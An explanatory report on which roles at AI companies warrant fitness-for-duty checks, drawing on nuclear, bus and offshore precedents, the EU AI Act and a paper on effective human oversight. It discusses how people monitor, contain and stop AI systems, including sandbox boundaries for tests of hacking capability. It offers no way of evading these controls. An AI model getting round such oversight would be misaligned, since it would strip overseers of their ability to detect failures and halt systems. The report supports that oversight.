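# Deciding which AI development and oversight roles need fitness-for-duty checks

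## What a safety-sensitive role is

Employers use fitness-for-duty checks to make sure that people whose mistakes could cause serious harm are in a condition to work safely. The checks range from limits on working hours to medical examinations and alcohol tests. They are common in aviation, rail and nuclear power, where a drowsy or drunk operator can endanger many lives. Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems also employ people whose lapses could do damage, including those who start autonomous software agents, approve the release of new models, or watch running systems and step in when something goes wrong. Most of them work at a desk, and few have a job title that suggests danger.

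Fitness-for-duty checks intrude on private life, so an employer has to decide which roles warrant them. This formal decision is called designation, and it depends on a few terms that people often confuse with one another.

### Impairment and fitness for duty

Impairment is a temporary or lasting loss of the ability to do a task safely, whatever the cause. The fact sheet for CSA Group's *CSA Z1008:21, Management of impairment in the workplace*, a Canadian standard, lists fatigue, stress, medical conditions and substance use as possible causes. The standard itself, as quoted in a Government of Canada publication (2021), defines impairment slightly more narrowly, as a "temporary physical, psychological, or physiological state" of the worker that worsens performance or creates a hazard. That wording leaves out lasting conditions such as a progressive loss of eyesight, even though they matter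 just as much to anyone who depends on the work.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Fitness for duty* defines fitness for duty as being "physically, physiologically and psychologically capable of competently and safely performing their tasks". *Fit For Duty*, from the workers' compensation board of Prince Edward Island, uses almost the same words for workplaces in general, so the definition isn't specific to reactors. Both versions tie fitness to particular tasks, so an engineer with a migraine may be fit to write documentation but unfit to watch a screen of alarms for six hours.

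Fitness also concerns the person's state at the time of the work. *Impaired at Work* is a Canadian Human Rights Commission guide for federally regulated employers on accommodating employees who are dependent on a substance. The Commission points out that such an employee may never be impaired on the job. It also warns employers against inferring impairment from a positive drug test, which proves only that traces of the drug are in the body, whereas a breathalyser measures the alcohol present at that moment. Erratic behaviour, lateness and declining work may come from substance dependence, but the Commission lists other explanations, including a different disability, conflict at work and the strain of caring for a relative.

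### Safety-sensitive and safety-critical roles

A safety-sensitive role is one in which impaired performance could directly cause significant harm to people, property or the environment. Safety-critical roles are a narrower top tier, in which people's acts and decisions affect safety most directly and immediately. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission uses both tiers, classing control-room operators as safety-critical and fire brigades as safety-sensitive. It wrote random alcohol and drug testing into its requirements only for safety-critical roles. A role's designation therefore affects whether the person who holds it can be tested. The Canadian Human Rights Commission advises employers that they are rarely allowed to test anyone outside a safety-sensitive position.

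The US Department of Transportation has a comparable category. Its *DOT Order 3910.1 Series Appendix A* classifies a position as "safety/security critical" if the work has a "direct and immediate impact" on national security, policing, or the public's lives, health or property. The category also includes every employee whose position requires access to classified information, whatever their occupation. Classifying roles by what employees can access is also useful for AI work.

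People disagree about how precisely a legislature should define these terms. The House of Commons of Canada's transcript records an argument about this from September 2017, when a committee was studying the bill to legalise recreational cannabis. Norm Keith, a lawyer who represents employers, wanted Parliament to define "safety sensitive position" in the Canada Labour Code. Three of his other four proposals depended on that definition because they would apply to people in such positions: random testing, a duty to disclose prescriptions, and protection for workers who admit to a dependence. Without a definition, he said, employers and unions dispute which jobs qualify one job at a time, in "literally hundreds of cases every year". He gave no source for that number at the hearing, and he conceded that a statutory definition would not answer everything.

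Brenda Baxter, a senior official in the federal labour programme, thought a single definition for all workplaces would not work. She told the committee that case law already provided a usable definition of a safety-sensitive job as one in which incapacity from drugs or alcohol could create a "direct and significant risk of injury" to the employee, to others or to the environment. She also wanted employers and employees to identify the hazards of their own workplace together and use them to determine which jobs are safety-sensitive.

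Don Davies, a member of the committee, said that an engineer's miscalculation can bring down a bridge, and that architects, surgeons and armed police are also responsible for people's lives. He asked whether Keith would test all of them at random. Keith replied that a definition might or might not include engineers.

The word "direct" determines which roles count as safety-sensitive. A surgeon's mistake affects the patient immediately, whereas colleagues and inspectors normally have a chance to catch a bridge engineer's error before anyone drives over the bridge. If nobody checks the calculation, the engineer's position is much closer to the surgeon's. A statute can set the test, but someone still has to apply it to the way a particular employer organises its work, and Baxter had the stronger argument on this point. A weaker version of Keith's complaint still holds, because a common test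 would at least mean that everyone was debating the same question.

The case-law definition is too narrow for AI work in two ways. It mentions only drugs and alcohol, probably because it came out of disputes over testing. It therefore excludes a sober operator who has been awake for twenty hours, even though Baxter told the committee that fatigue can impair. It also leaves out damage to property, which matters when a likely accident is an agent wrecking someone else's computers. Baxter's method, a conversation between employer and staff about workplace hazards, does not include the people most exposed to an AI failure, who may be on another continent.

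### Two engineers with the same title

The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction (CCSA) describes safety-sensitive positions as jobs in which a person's "actions, decisions or inattention" could result in serious harm. It adds that positions that are not safety-sensitive usually involve administrative, support or office-based work. The two statements are consistent enough in most industries, but they can conflict in an AI company, where an office-based job can meet the definition of safety-sensitive.

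Suppose Mara and Tom are research engineers on the same team who work on agents, AI programs that carry out long chains of actions without a person approving each step. Mara can start an agent with open internet access from her own terminal, alone, at any hour. Tom can write an identical launch file, but his agents have no outside connection until a colleague reads and approves the file.

Suppose Mara and Tom each make the same mistake at two in the morning, at the end of a sixteen-hour day. Each means to restrict the agent to a list of test machines but leaves the list empty, which the software treats as permission to contact any machine. Mara's agent starts probing strangers' servers within seconds, and nobody is due to check it for hours. Tom's file waits in a queue until a rested colleague reviews it. That review is a barrier, meaning a later check, human or technical, that can catch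 an error before it causes harm.

Given these facts, Mara's role is safety-sensitive, and it may be safety-critical if the agent is good at breaking into systems. Tom's role is neither, although he has the same title, training and desk.

A role's classification depends on how the work is actually done. If Tom's colleague approves every file without reading it, or if Tom gets emergency permission to skip the review during an outage, his role becomes as sensitive as Mara's even though his contract hasn't changed. The reviewer's role should be assessed too, because Tom's role is harmless only while the reviewer pays attention. A serious-sounding title can also make a role seem more sensitive than it is. A "head of AI safety" who writes policy papers that ten people read before publication may have no task in which a mistake after a bad night could hurt anyone.

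### Impairment, incompetence and malice

Mara could have left the list empty for other reasons. She might never have learned how the software treats an empty list, in which case sleep would not have helped. Or she might have left it empty on purpose. The damage would be the same, but the employer would need to respond differently in each case.

An impaired person has the skill and the will to do the task but temporarily cannot do it. The remedy is to take her off the task, let her rest or get treatment, and bring her back when she is fit. Someone who lacks the skill needs training or a different job. The remedies for malice are restricted access, logs, a second person's approval and, where there is suspicion, an investigation.

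Employers who confuse these problems waste effort and may do harm. An alcohol test won't detect a sober saboteur, and a training course won't help an expert who has gone a night without sleep. Treating illness as misconduct also carries legal risk. According to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, an employer who sees signs of possible substance dependence must first discuss accommodation with the employee, and disciplining the employee without doing so may violate the Canadian Human Rights Act.

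Fitness can be confused with competence because the CNSC definition of fitness contains the word "competently". Fitness in that sense assumes the person has the skill and concerns whether they can use it now. A well-rested novice is still not ready to run a control room, but a fitness check is not the right way to find that out. Some barriers work whatever makes a person unsafe in the role. A second engineer who has to approve each launch can stop a colleague who is exhausted, badly trained or hostile, which is a good reason to consider adding a barrier before testing people.

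### Four conditions of effective oversight

The same distinctions appear in research on oversight personnel, the people an organisation assigns to watch an AI system, detect failures and intervene. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and derive four conditions an overseer must meet.

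- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone with a broken stop button has none.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any course of action that is open and then follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

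The first three conditions together make up the paper's definition of moral responsibility, so the paper summarizes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and calling an overseer effective means that he or she is effective enough for the setting.

Impairment undermines oversight mainly by reducing self-control, which Sterz and colleagues say a person can lose through, for example, severe sleep deprivation, the influence of substances or an active seizure. Ill intent violates the fourth condition. Their example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings of applicants of colour. They treat competence as something that makes an overseer more likely to gain and keep the knowledge and self-control the job demands, rather than as a separate condition.

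The match is imperfect because the paper's overview of what helps and hinders oversight lists exhaustion as a hindrance to epistemic access and fitting intentions as well as to self-control. This is plausible, since a worn-out person misses warnings, loses track of what is happening and eventually stops caring. But the paper is conceptual, and by its own account some of these links need considerable empirical research. It gives a reason to expect that fatigue can defeat oversight but does not measure how often it does.

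Self-control can also fail in a person who is rested, sober and well. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles becomes ineffective if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A fitness check won't find anything wrong with that overseer, so the employer has to redesign the job. An employer can also apply the four conditions to jobs outside oversight, such as Mara's. Sterz and colleagues consider their definition broad enough for many roles along the AI pipeline.

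### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal provisions on human oversight. Sterz and colleagues analyse the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 and later corrected. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop AI systems) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

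Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

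Article 26(2) deals with overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

The Article 14(4) list does not cover whether the overseer is rested, sober or well, and fitness is not among the four things that Sterz and colleagues draw from Article 26(2). The closest item in the list is automation bias, which Sterz and colleagues find out of place because it singles out one psychological weakness when others, such as exhaustion, also affect oversight.

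A lawyer could still argue that the duty is implicit, because oversight has to be effective and someone who is falling asleep can't monitor a system or stop it in time. Sterz and colleagues also see a need for self-control behind the provisions on overriding and stopping. But Article 14 is mainly about design, and a provider cannot know whether its customer's night staff are rested. The reference to support in Article 26(2) seems a better basis for the argument, though a weak one. Courts will have to settle what "effective" means case by case, and until they do, employers will find no instruction in these provisions on whether to check overseers for fatigue.

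Mara is even further from their reach. Article 14 covers the oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use, but she is an engineer starting an experimental agent inside the company that built it. General workplace law covers part of the gap. Keith told the House of Commons of Canada committee that the Canada Labour Code and every provincial statute oblige employers to keep the workplace safe for all workers. A Canadian AI company therefore already has to address the risk from a drowsy electrician in its data centre. It is much less clear whether that duty extends to a drowsy engineer whose agent damages a stranger's computers.

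## How regulated industries decide which roles are covered

AI companies have no fitness-for-duty rules written for them, but they can borrow from older industries. Regulators and employers in those industries use four methods to decide which roles to cover. They list posts, list functions, set a test of how much harm an error could do, or cover everyone with access to a certain place. Most rules combine two or more of these methods, and the choice affects who is covered. For example, a technician who maintains equipment at a nuclear power plant faces random drug tests in the United States, but Canada's rules for nuclear sites do not require them for that job.

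### Lists of posts

Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, lists the covered roles in section 4.1 of *Fitness for Duty, Volume II* (2021), which applies to high-security nuclear sites. The safety-critical tier consists of "workers certified under Class I Nuclear Facilities Regulations" (the certified control-room staff of power plants) and the on-site nuclear response force, which defends the plant against attack. The safety-sensitive tier consists of certified health physicists (specialists in radiation protection), nuclear security officers and certain other security staff, and the emergency response teams or fire brigade.

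Workers in both tiers must take alcohol and drug tests when there are reasonable grounds, after a significant incident, and after a health professional confirms a substance use disorder. Workers in the safety-critical tier must also take random tests and a test before placement, but the CNSC put these two additional requirements on hold while the Federal Court reviewed them.

With a list, a plant manager can look up a post and know whether it is covered, which avoids the job-by-job disputes that Norm Keith complained of to the parliamentary committee. A list works in a control room because the regulator certifies each person for a known set of duties, so the post is a good guide to what its holder does. Even there, certification alone does not put a post in the top tier. Health physicists are also certified, but the regulator excluded them from that tier by name.

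Neither of Canada's testing tiers covers maintenance workers, or engineers and managers who hold no certificate. A badly repaired valve can be as dangerous as a wrongly thrown switch, so the omission of maintenance workers matters. A separate regulation does require every licensee to train supervisors to recognise worrying changes of behaviour in "all personnel, including contractors".

### Lists of functions

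A rule can also cover people because of what they do, whatever their position. US drug-testing rules for bus drivers work this way. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Decision on the Policy Issue* (2005) deals with the testing policy of Autocar Connaisseur, a Quebec bus company whose drivers sometimes crossed the border. According to evidence that the tribunal repeats, American law required pre-employment, random, post-accident and for-cause drug tests for anyone driving a bus in the United States, and for Canadian drivers with "the reasonable potential for crossing the border". An expert witness explained that this meant any driver who "can, will or does cross the border", and that a company could pay up to US$10,000 for each untested driver on each trip.

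That broad wording made sense because demand for coach trips varies. A company might send no buses to the United States one month and twenty the next, so a rule limited to drivers with regular American routes would have missed many of those who drove there.

A functional rule covers the occasional driver whom a list of posts would leave out, but it covers only the functions its drafters thought of. A rule about driving, for example, would exclude a dispatcher who doesn't drive but has a large effect on safety by persuading an exhausted driver to take one more trip.

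### Tests of consequence

Autocar Connaisseur's policy based coverage on the harm an error could cause. It defined a safety-sensitive position as one in which people have "a key and direct role in an operation" where impairment from substance use could lead to a significant incident. The incident had to involve death, serious injury, or significant damage to property or the environment. The US Department of Transportation's "direct and immediate impact" category is a similar test.

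The company's wording is broader than the case-law definition that Brenda Baxter gave to Parliament, because it includes property. Like hers, it leaves out fatigue and illness. It can cover a job that nobody foresaw when the company wrote the policy, but people can argue over what "key", "direct" and "significant" mean. The company seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it added a plain functional rule that anyone who has to operate a company vehicle, "either as part of their regular duties or from time to time", holds a safety-sensitive position.

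Regulators can remove some of the vagueness by setting a numerical limit. In May 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed separate rules for microreactors and other reactors whose accidents would do comparatively little damage. According to the law firm Pillsbury, some operators of these reactors could design their own fitness-for-duty programme instead of following the standard one. To qualify, an operator would have to show either that the reactor would need no human action to keep the radiation dose within 1 rem after an accident began, or that no credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above 1 rem.

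This test applies to a whole facility and is based on the worst credible harm. The company has to prove that the harm from an error would be tolerable, so any doubt counts against it. A reactor that passes still needs a fitness programme, and the company must satisfy the NRC that the programme suits the risk. The approach depends on a single quantity, the radiation dose, which engineers know how to estimate.

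### Access to a place or a system

The main US nuclear rules start with who has physical access. Everyone with "unescorted access" to the protected area of a power reactor, its guarded inner zone, must be in a fitness-for-duty (FFD) programme. That includes a clerk whose office is inside the protected area. The current text is in *FFD program applicability to categories of individuals* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

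A person's duties then determine how much of the programme applies. The controls on working hours cover only people who have access and also do one of five kinds of work:

- operating important plant equipment, or directing its operation on site;
- maintaining such equipment, or directing its maintenance on site;
- radiation-protection or chemistry duties that the minimum emergency crew needs;
- fire-brigade duties that require an understanding of how fire affects safe shutdown;
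- security work, including armed guarding and staffing the alarm station.

Equipment counts as important if "a risk-informed evaluation process has shown" that it matters to public health and safety. The regulation therefore combines three of the four methods. It uses access to decide who is in the testing programme, function to decide who also has limits on their hours, and an assessment of consequences to decide which equipment counts as important.

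Physical access to a plant is a poor guide to which roles to cover when people can affect the plant from elsewhere. A March 2026 rule for a new class of reactor licences addresses this by extending coverage to people with unescorted access to remote facilities from which someone can operate safety-significant systems. It also covers people without access to the plant who "make decisions and/or direct actions regarding plant safety and security", and those who take part in emergency response remotely.

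Access to information can also be enough for a role to be covered. Where a licensee holds material directly usable in a nuclear weapon, the regulation covers people who "create or have access to procedures or records" for safeguarding it, along with those who measure, move or guard it. The regulation also covers staff who run the fitness programme, such as those who choose people for testing, judge their fitness, or can link a result to a name. This is sensible because an impaired or dishonest programme officer could disable the checks on everyone else.

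The regulation leaves out NRC employees, police officers and outside fire crews who respond at the site. It also leaves out medical staff who work elsewhere and only occasionally help with the programme. The method still covers a great many people, including some who could do little harm.

### The 2026 proposal to halve random testing

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed to test many of these people less often, cutting the annual rate of random tests from 50 percent to 25 percent for most employees of the licensees, the companies that run the plants. The rate is the number of tests in a year divided by the number of people in the pool, and someone who has just been tested can be picked again. If the draws are independent, an employee's chance of at least one test in a year would fall from about 39 percent to about 22 percent.

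The 50 percent testing rate would still apply to employees with critical safety or security functions. The NRC puts four groups in this category: licensed reactor operators, security personnel, the staff of the fitness programme, and supervisors who direct security duties or the operation or maintenance of safety- or security-related equipment. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* that contractors and vendors would also stay at 50 percent, and puts the overall reduction at about 12,600 tests a year.

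The NRC bases the change on about 35 years of annual reports from the industry. In those reports, contractors and vendors test positive two to three times as often as licensees' own employees, who also rarely try to cheat the tests. The agency concludes that testing the employees less would be safe.

The low positive rate may partly result from testing at 50 percent, because people who know that a test may come at any time have a reason to stay sober. The rate therefore doesn't show what would happen at 25 percent. New York State objected that the NRC had offered no substantive analysis and asked for a comprehensive one before any cut. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has also criticised the changes.

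Moltzen writes that licensees reported 1,174 workers failing tests in 2025, the highest total in five years, and a record 293 trying to cheat. These totals do not settle the argument because they cover the whole industry, and the dispute is about one part of the workforce. Moltzen also describes a reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who gave a sample for a random test in July 2025. He performed licensed duties two days later, before the laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the federal limit. Licensed operators would stay at the 50 percent rate, so his case is not an argument against the cut. It does show that a random test can detect drug use that no supervisor has reported, and that the result may come only after the person has gone back to work.

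The new line would also divide people who do the same job. The current regulation treats maintaining important equipment much like operating it. Under the proposal, an employee who carries out a repair would move to a 25 percent testing rate, while the supervisor who directs it and a contractor doing identical work would stay at 50 percent. The proposal separates them because it combines two criteria: how much harm an error could do and how often a group tests positive. The second criterion may be a reasonable way to allocate a testing budget, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the work is.

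The cut was still a proposal when Moltzen wrote on 17 September 2026, though the comment period had ended on 27 July. The proposal carries out an executive order of 23 May 2025, which requires final rules within 18 months, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The deadline is therefore in late November 2026, and the NRC could still change the rates before then.

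### Whether supervision takes a role off the list

Employers and regulators also disagree about whether directly supervised jobs should count as safety-sensitive. The designation may seem unnecessary if a manager would notice that someone is drunk or exhausted.

In 2003 the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal ordered the bus company Autocar Connaisseur to rewrite its drug-testing policy in consultation with the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The case began with a complaint by Salvatore Milazzo. The company and the Commission could not agree on who held a safety-sensitive position, and the tribunal had to consider the question. The Commission worried that the company would test mechanics who spent their days under supervision in the garage, so it wanted the definition to cover employees who drive company vehicles "and are not under regular supervision".

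The company replied that these words would defeat the purpose of the clause. It said it did not intend to test mechanics who never drove, but wanted to cover those who were licensed to drive a bus and sometimes did so as part of their work. Nobody supervises a mechanic when he takes a bus out on the road, even if he is supervised all day in the garage.

The tribunal agreed with the company in January 2005, holding that the extra words were unnecessary and would only create uncertainty about the meaning of "regular supervision". The company's definition stood, and it covered mechanics who were licensed to drive a bus and had to do so, even occasionally. The tribunal made no finding on mechanics who do not drive, because Milazzo's complaint was not about them, so the decision does not establish that everyone in the garage can be tested.

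Supervision did matter elsewhere in the case, when the tribunal accepted random testing of drivers in 2003 partly because the company could not watch them. Drivers could be away for up to thirty days, and a daily phone call to a dispatcher did not show whether they were fit to drive. The tribunal contrasted them with employees in earlier cases, who had worked under fairly close supervision in places such as bank offices. It thought one expert's proposal, which relied heavily on supervisors' observations, was less useful for people who work alone.

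The two decisions suggest that supervision should influence which checks an employer uses, but not whether the role is classed as safety-sensitive. Good supervision may make random testing unnecessary, since somebody can see the signs of impairment. But it does not make an error less harmful, and a foreman who watches a mechanic all morning cannot brake for him when he drives in the afternoon.

Anyone who builds safety- or security-related parts of a new reactor currently has to be in a fitness programme. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting companies give these workers an escort instead, which it allowed at the Vogtle plant in 2019 through an exemption. The escort would have to be in a fitness programme, but one without the rules on managing fatigue.

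That is a weak spot, since an escort who is too tired to pay attention is of little use. An escort may also notice that a welder is unsteady but miss a bad weld, which a later inspection would catch. A dependable safeguard like that inspection is a good reason to take a role off the list, but having a supervisor who watches only the worker is not.

The same proposal would let professionals assess a worker's fitness by video when somebody has raised a concern, but it would require a trained person in the room for fatigue assessments and for decisions about alcohol or drug testing. Pillsbury explains that a remote assessor may miss physical cues such as the smell of alcohol. Supervisors at an AI company whose engineers work from home may miss the same cues in daily supervision.

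### Remote operators of automated vehicles

The existing job closest to AI oversight is probably remotely monitoring or assisting driverless vehicles. California updated its rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The changes are the most significant since 2018, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026).

The new rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department aligned both definitions with J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, after companies complained that its draft did not match industry practice. Under that standard, a remote driver operates the vehicle from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the automated system meets a situation it can't handle, and the system keeps driving.

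The distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants matters for designation because a driver's mistake affects the vehicle immediately, like a bus driver's, while an assistant's bad advice goes first to the vehicle's software. The software may be a barrier if it can reject a dangerous suggestion, but if it does whatever the assistant proposes, the two jobs are equally sensitive.

California sets licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff for autonomous vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These requirements concern competence rather than fitness for duty, so on their own they give an AI company no precedent for limiting hours or testing for alcohol and drugs. The same update lifted a ban on autonomous vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more,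 so a remote operator's mistake could do more harm.

Test drivers, who supervise an automated vehicle during the first phase of testing, have duties even closer to those of AI oversight personnel. The California DMV expects them to monitor the traffic around the vehicle, how its steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system behaves. They must also be able to take over immediately.

### What each method would do in an AI company

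An AI company that copied Canada's list of posts would have to decide whether to include "research engineer". Mara and Tom both have that title, so either answer would be wrong for one of them. The company could avoid this by issuing its own certificate to people who may launch agents without review and listing everyone who holds one, but it would then be listing people by function rather than by title.

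A list of functions would separate Mara from Tom. It might include starting agents with outside access, approving model releases, and watching running systems with the duty to stop them. The company should copy the words "from time to time" from the bus policy, so that Tom is covered if he sometimes gets emergency permission to skip the review. The company would need to revise the list often, because engineers may be using a tool in June that did not exist in January.

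A test based on consequences copes better with new tools, but two managers could disagree about whether a role's part in an accident would be "direct". AI work has no agreed unit of harm that could be used to set a threshold like the 1 rem limit. The company could still adopt the burden of proof from the microreactor proposal and treat a doubtful role as safety-sensitive until someone shows that no credible error in it could cause serious harm. This would give managers a reason to examine how the work is done, when they might otherwise assume that an office job is safe.

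Access to systems is a much better guide to which roles to cover than access to the building, which would include a receptionist and miss an engineer who launches agents from home. A company can list every account that can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), change live systems or switch off an alarm, and an outsider can audit the list. The list would include people who hold a permission but never use it. Many of them could give up the permission, which would take them off the list and reduce the risk without testing anyone. The company should also include the people who grant permissions, for the same reason that the US nuclear rules cover the staff of the fitness programme.

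Choosing roles by system access would still miss some important people. A night monitor may have only a screen of alerts and a telephone, but if she falls asleep, nobody will call the engineer who can stop the agent. A manager may have no login but be able to order a launch. The US rule of March 2026 covers people who direct safety actions without entering the plant, and an AI company should cover the equivalent roles.

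The layered US approach is therefore the best model. An AI company can start with system permissions, add the people who watch or give orders, and then use functions and consequences to decide who needs more than basic measures. But it should not copy the lower testing rate for groups that seldom test positive, because a new programme has no results to support that distinction. The NRC has decades of results, though even these leave doubts.

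## Listing the AI tasks in which a human lapse can cause harm

Before a company can designate roles by permission, function and consequence, it needs to know what its people do, and it can't learn this from their job titles. Oil refineries, gas terminals and offshore platforms use a method called safety-critical task analysis to find the tasks in which a person's failure could lead to a major accident. Most of this method also applies to AI work.

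### What makes a task safety-critical

The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020) defines a safety-critical task as one where human factors "could cause, or contribute to, a major accident", or fail to reduce its effects. Some of its examples are obviously dangerous, such as loading liquefied gas into a road tanker. Others are less obviously dangerous, such as overriding a gas detector or inspecting a firewater pump that may go unused for years.

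UKOPA's *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025), a set of slides from an association of British pipeline operators, sorts tasks by their part in an accident. Opening up a pipe can start an accident, closing an emergency valve can interrupt it, and poor maintenance of a pressure alarm can let it get worse. AI work includes all three kinds of task. Mara can start an accident by launching an agent, and the night monitor can interrupt it by phoning an engineer. The technician who maintains the alerting software can make it worse without touching the agent.

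Calling a task "critical" does not determine the tier of the person who does it. Someone may do a safety-critical task and still need no designation if a reliable barrier follows the task.

The Energy Institute's first step is to list the major hazards of the site. A company that starts with the tasks may spend much effort on tasks that hardly affect the overall risk. The guidance also leaves out everyday injuries, such as a finger caught while someone tightens a bolt. An AI developer might list three hazards: an agent that damages strangers' computers, the theft of a powerful model, and a release that gives the public dangerous help. A radiology department that uses AI to read head scans might begin with just one, a missed brain bleed.

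### Six questions about each system

The company then takes each AI system in turn and asks:

- Who can start it?
- Who can change it?
- Who can widen its access to tools, data or networks?
- Who can approve its release?
- Who would notice that it is failing?
- Who can stop it?

For every person who comes up, the company records what would happen if that person made a mistake, acted too slowly or did nothing.

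The Energy Institute has a more detailed set of about thirty prompts for the ways a step can go wrong, and many of them fit AI work unchanged. "Right operation on wrong object" would cover an engineer who stops the wrong agent, and "right check on wrong object" would cover a reviewer who reads yesterday's version of a launch file. The Energy Institute acknowledges that applying every prompt to every step would usually take too much work. The company can reasonably start with the three broad failures and keep the full set for the tasks that turn out to matter most.

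People can easily describe a task too narrowly or too broadly. The Energy Institute gives the example of a worker draining a tank of liquefied gas. "Open valve" is too narrow, because the worker may already have gone to the wrong tank or misread its level. "Draining operation" is too broad, because draining different things involves different steps. In Mara's case, "launch an agent with open internet access" is about right. "Press the launch button" would leave out her earlier mistake of leaving the list of test machines empty, and "run experiments" would cover too much for anyone to say what might go wrong.

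The Energy Institute also wants every description to start with a verb, so that the analysis stays on tasks rather than vaguer things such as a person's job. This rule would exclude an entry such as "responsible for agent safety". Diagnosing a fault, making a decision and passing on information count as tasks, as physical actions do, and they make up most of the work of AI staff.

The results go into a register. Mara's entry might look like this:

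- **Task:** launch an agent with open internet access.
- **Steps:** choose the model, list the permitted machines, set a time limit, start the run.
- **People and hours:** Mara and anyone else with the permission, at any hour.
- **If she errs:** the agent may attack strangers' servers.
- **If she is slow or does nothing:** the experiment waits.
- **Later barriers:** none until somebody reads the logs.

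Tom's entry would differ mainly in its last line, which would list his colleague's review. That line matters most for designation, so someone should find out how long the colleague usually spends on each file.

### Where to look for tasks

A company can start its list with its written procedures, but it needs other sources too. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects how offshore oil and gas operators manage human error. *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021) tells its inspectors that relying only on existing procedures is not enough, because some tasks have none. HSE expects operators to use several methods, including hazard studies and walking through the system, and to involve people who do the work.

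According to the Energy Institute, energy companies tend to overlook maintenance, inspection and testing tasks, often because nobody has written a procedure for them. The institute suggests looking for moments when someone tests or repairs a safety device, since the person may forget to put it back into service. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer may turn off a content filter to measure what a model does without it, or silence a noisy alert while repairing a server. Turning the filter or the alert back on should be listed as a separate task.

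The permissions list recommended for finding roles also helps identify tasks, because each powerful permission allows at least one task. An analyst has to find the tasks that need no permission by sitting with staff while they walk through a task and explain each step. The Energy Institute prefers this to watching the real job, because the analyst learns why people do things and doesn't interrupt them at a bad moment.

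Staff may have to admit that they skip checks. The Energy Institute therefore advises managers to promise no repercussions, and analysts not to attribute anything to individuals. An AI company has an extra reason to follow this advice, because if engineers suspect that an honest answer will lead to a drug test, they will describe the official procedure rather than what they actually do, and the register will be wrong.

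The analyst can check the finished list against incident reports, including those from other companies with similar systems. For each incident, the analyst should identify the human task that could have kept the first error from causing harm, then see whether the list includes it. A missed alert in such a report is evidence that watching alerts matters, but nobody should assume that the person who missed it was tired or drunk unless the investigators found so.

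Henderson, a consultant who helps hazardous sites identify safety-critical tasks, explains that HSE requires them to find those "where humans may initiate or fail to mitigate a major incident". His *Task identification for Human Factors Safety Critical Task Analysis* reports that many sites have had trouble with this, since a site that identifies too few tasks may miss something important. The Energy Institute describes some sites that err the other way by declaring every procedure safety-critical, which leaves them with too much to analyse and no priorities.

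*Critical task analysis* (2026), from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, advises companies to concentrate on tasks within the controls that are critical to preventing or limiting an event. The Energy Institute similarly tells beginners to start with "sharp end" tasks and leave supporting work, such as audits and the management of changes, for later. AI companies should also leave audits for later, but they should probably treat approving changes as a sharp-end task. A change to a refinery may take months to build, whereas an engineer can change a model's safeguards for every user in minutes.

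### The tasks at an AI developer

A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) would probably find at least the seven tasks below in which a human lapse can cause harm. "Tool access" means the model can use software such as a web browser or a command line, and "triage" means sorting alerts by urgency.

| Task | If the person errs | If the person is slow | If the person does nothing |
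|---|---|---|---|
| Configure a test environment | The model can reach real computers outside the test | The test starts late | Default settings stay in place, safe or not |
| Launch a training run with tool access | The model trains with permissions it should not have | Training starts late | No run starts |
| Set safeguards | The model gives dangerous help, or refuses harmless requests | A known weakness stays open longer | The weakness stays open |
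| Sign off a release | A model with a serious fault reaches the public | The launch slips | The launch does not happen |
| Triage alerts | A real alarm goes in with the false ones | The harm grows while the alert waits | Nobody else learns of the problem |
| Respond on call | The engineer stops the wrong system or restarts too soon | The system does more damage | The system keeps running |
| Guard model weights | An outsider obtains a copy | Someone who has left keeps access for days | A theft goes unnoticed |

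The last two columns separate tasks in which people can cause harm only by acting badly from tasks in which they can also cause it by failing to act. Launch and release tasks are the first kind, and monitoring and response tasks are the second. An exhausted engineer can usually put off a launch until the morning safely, but an exhausted monitor who puts off an alert that long may cause an accident. A company that looks only for harmful actions will therefore miss much of its oversight staff.

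Delaying release approval is normally harmless, but if the new version repairs a dangerous fault, users keep running the faulty version until someone approves the release. The same person may therefore need to be careful with one release and quick with another.

A lapse in configuring a test environment can cause harm, though the task may be overlooked because no customer is using the model. Developers sometimes test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computers, by letting it try. The model may also run without its usual safeguards so that the developer can measure its full ability. In such a test, the boundary around the environment may be the only thing protecting outsiders. Setting that boundary is therefore a safety-critical task, and so is monitoring the test with the power to halt it.

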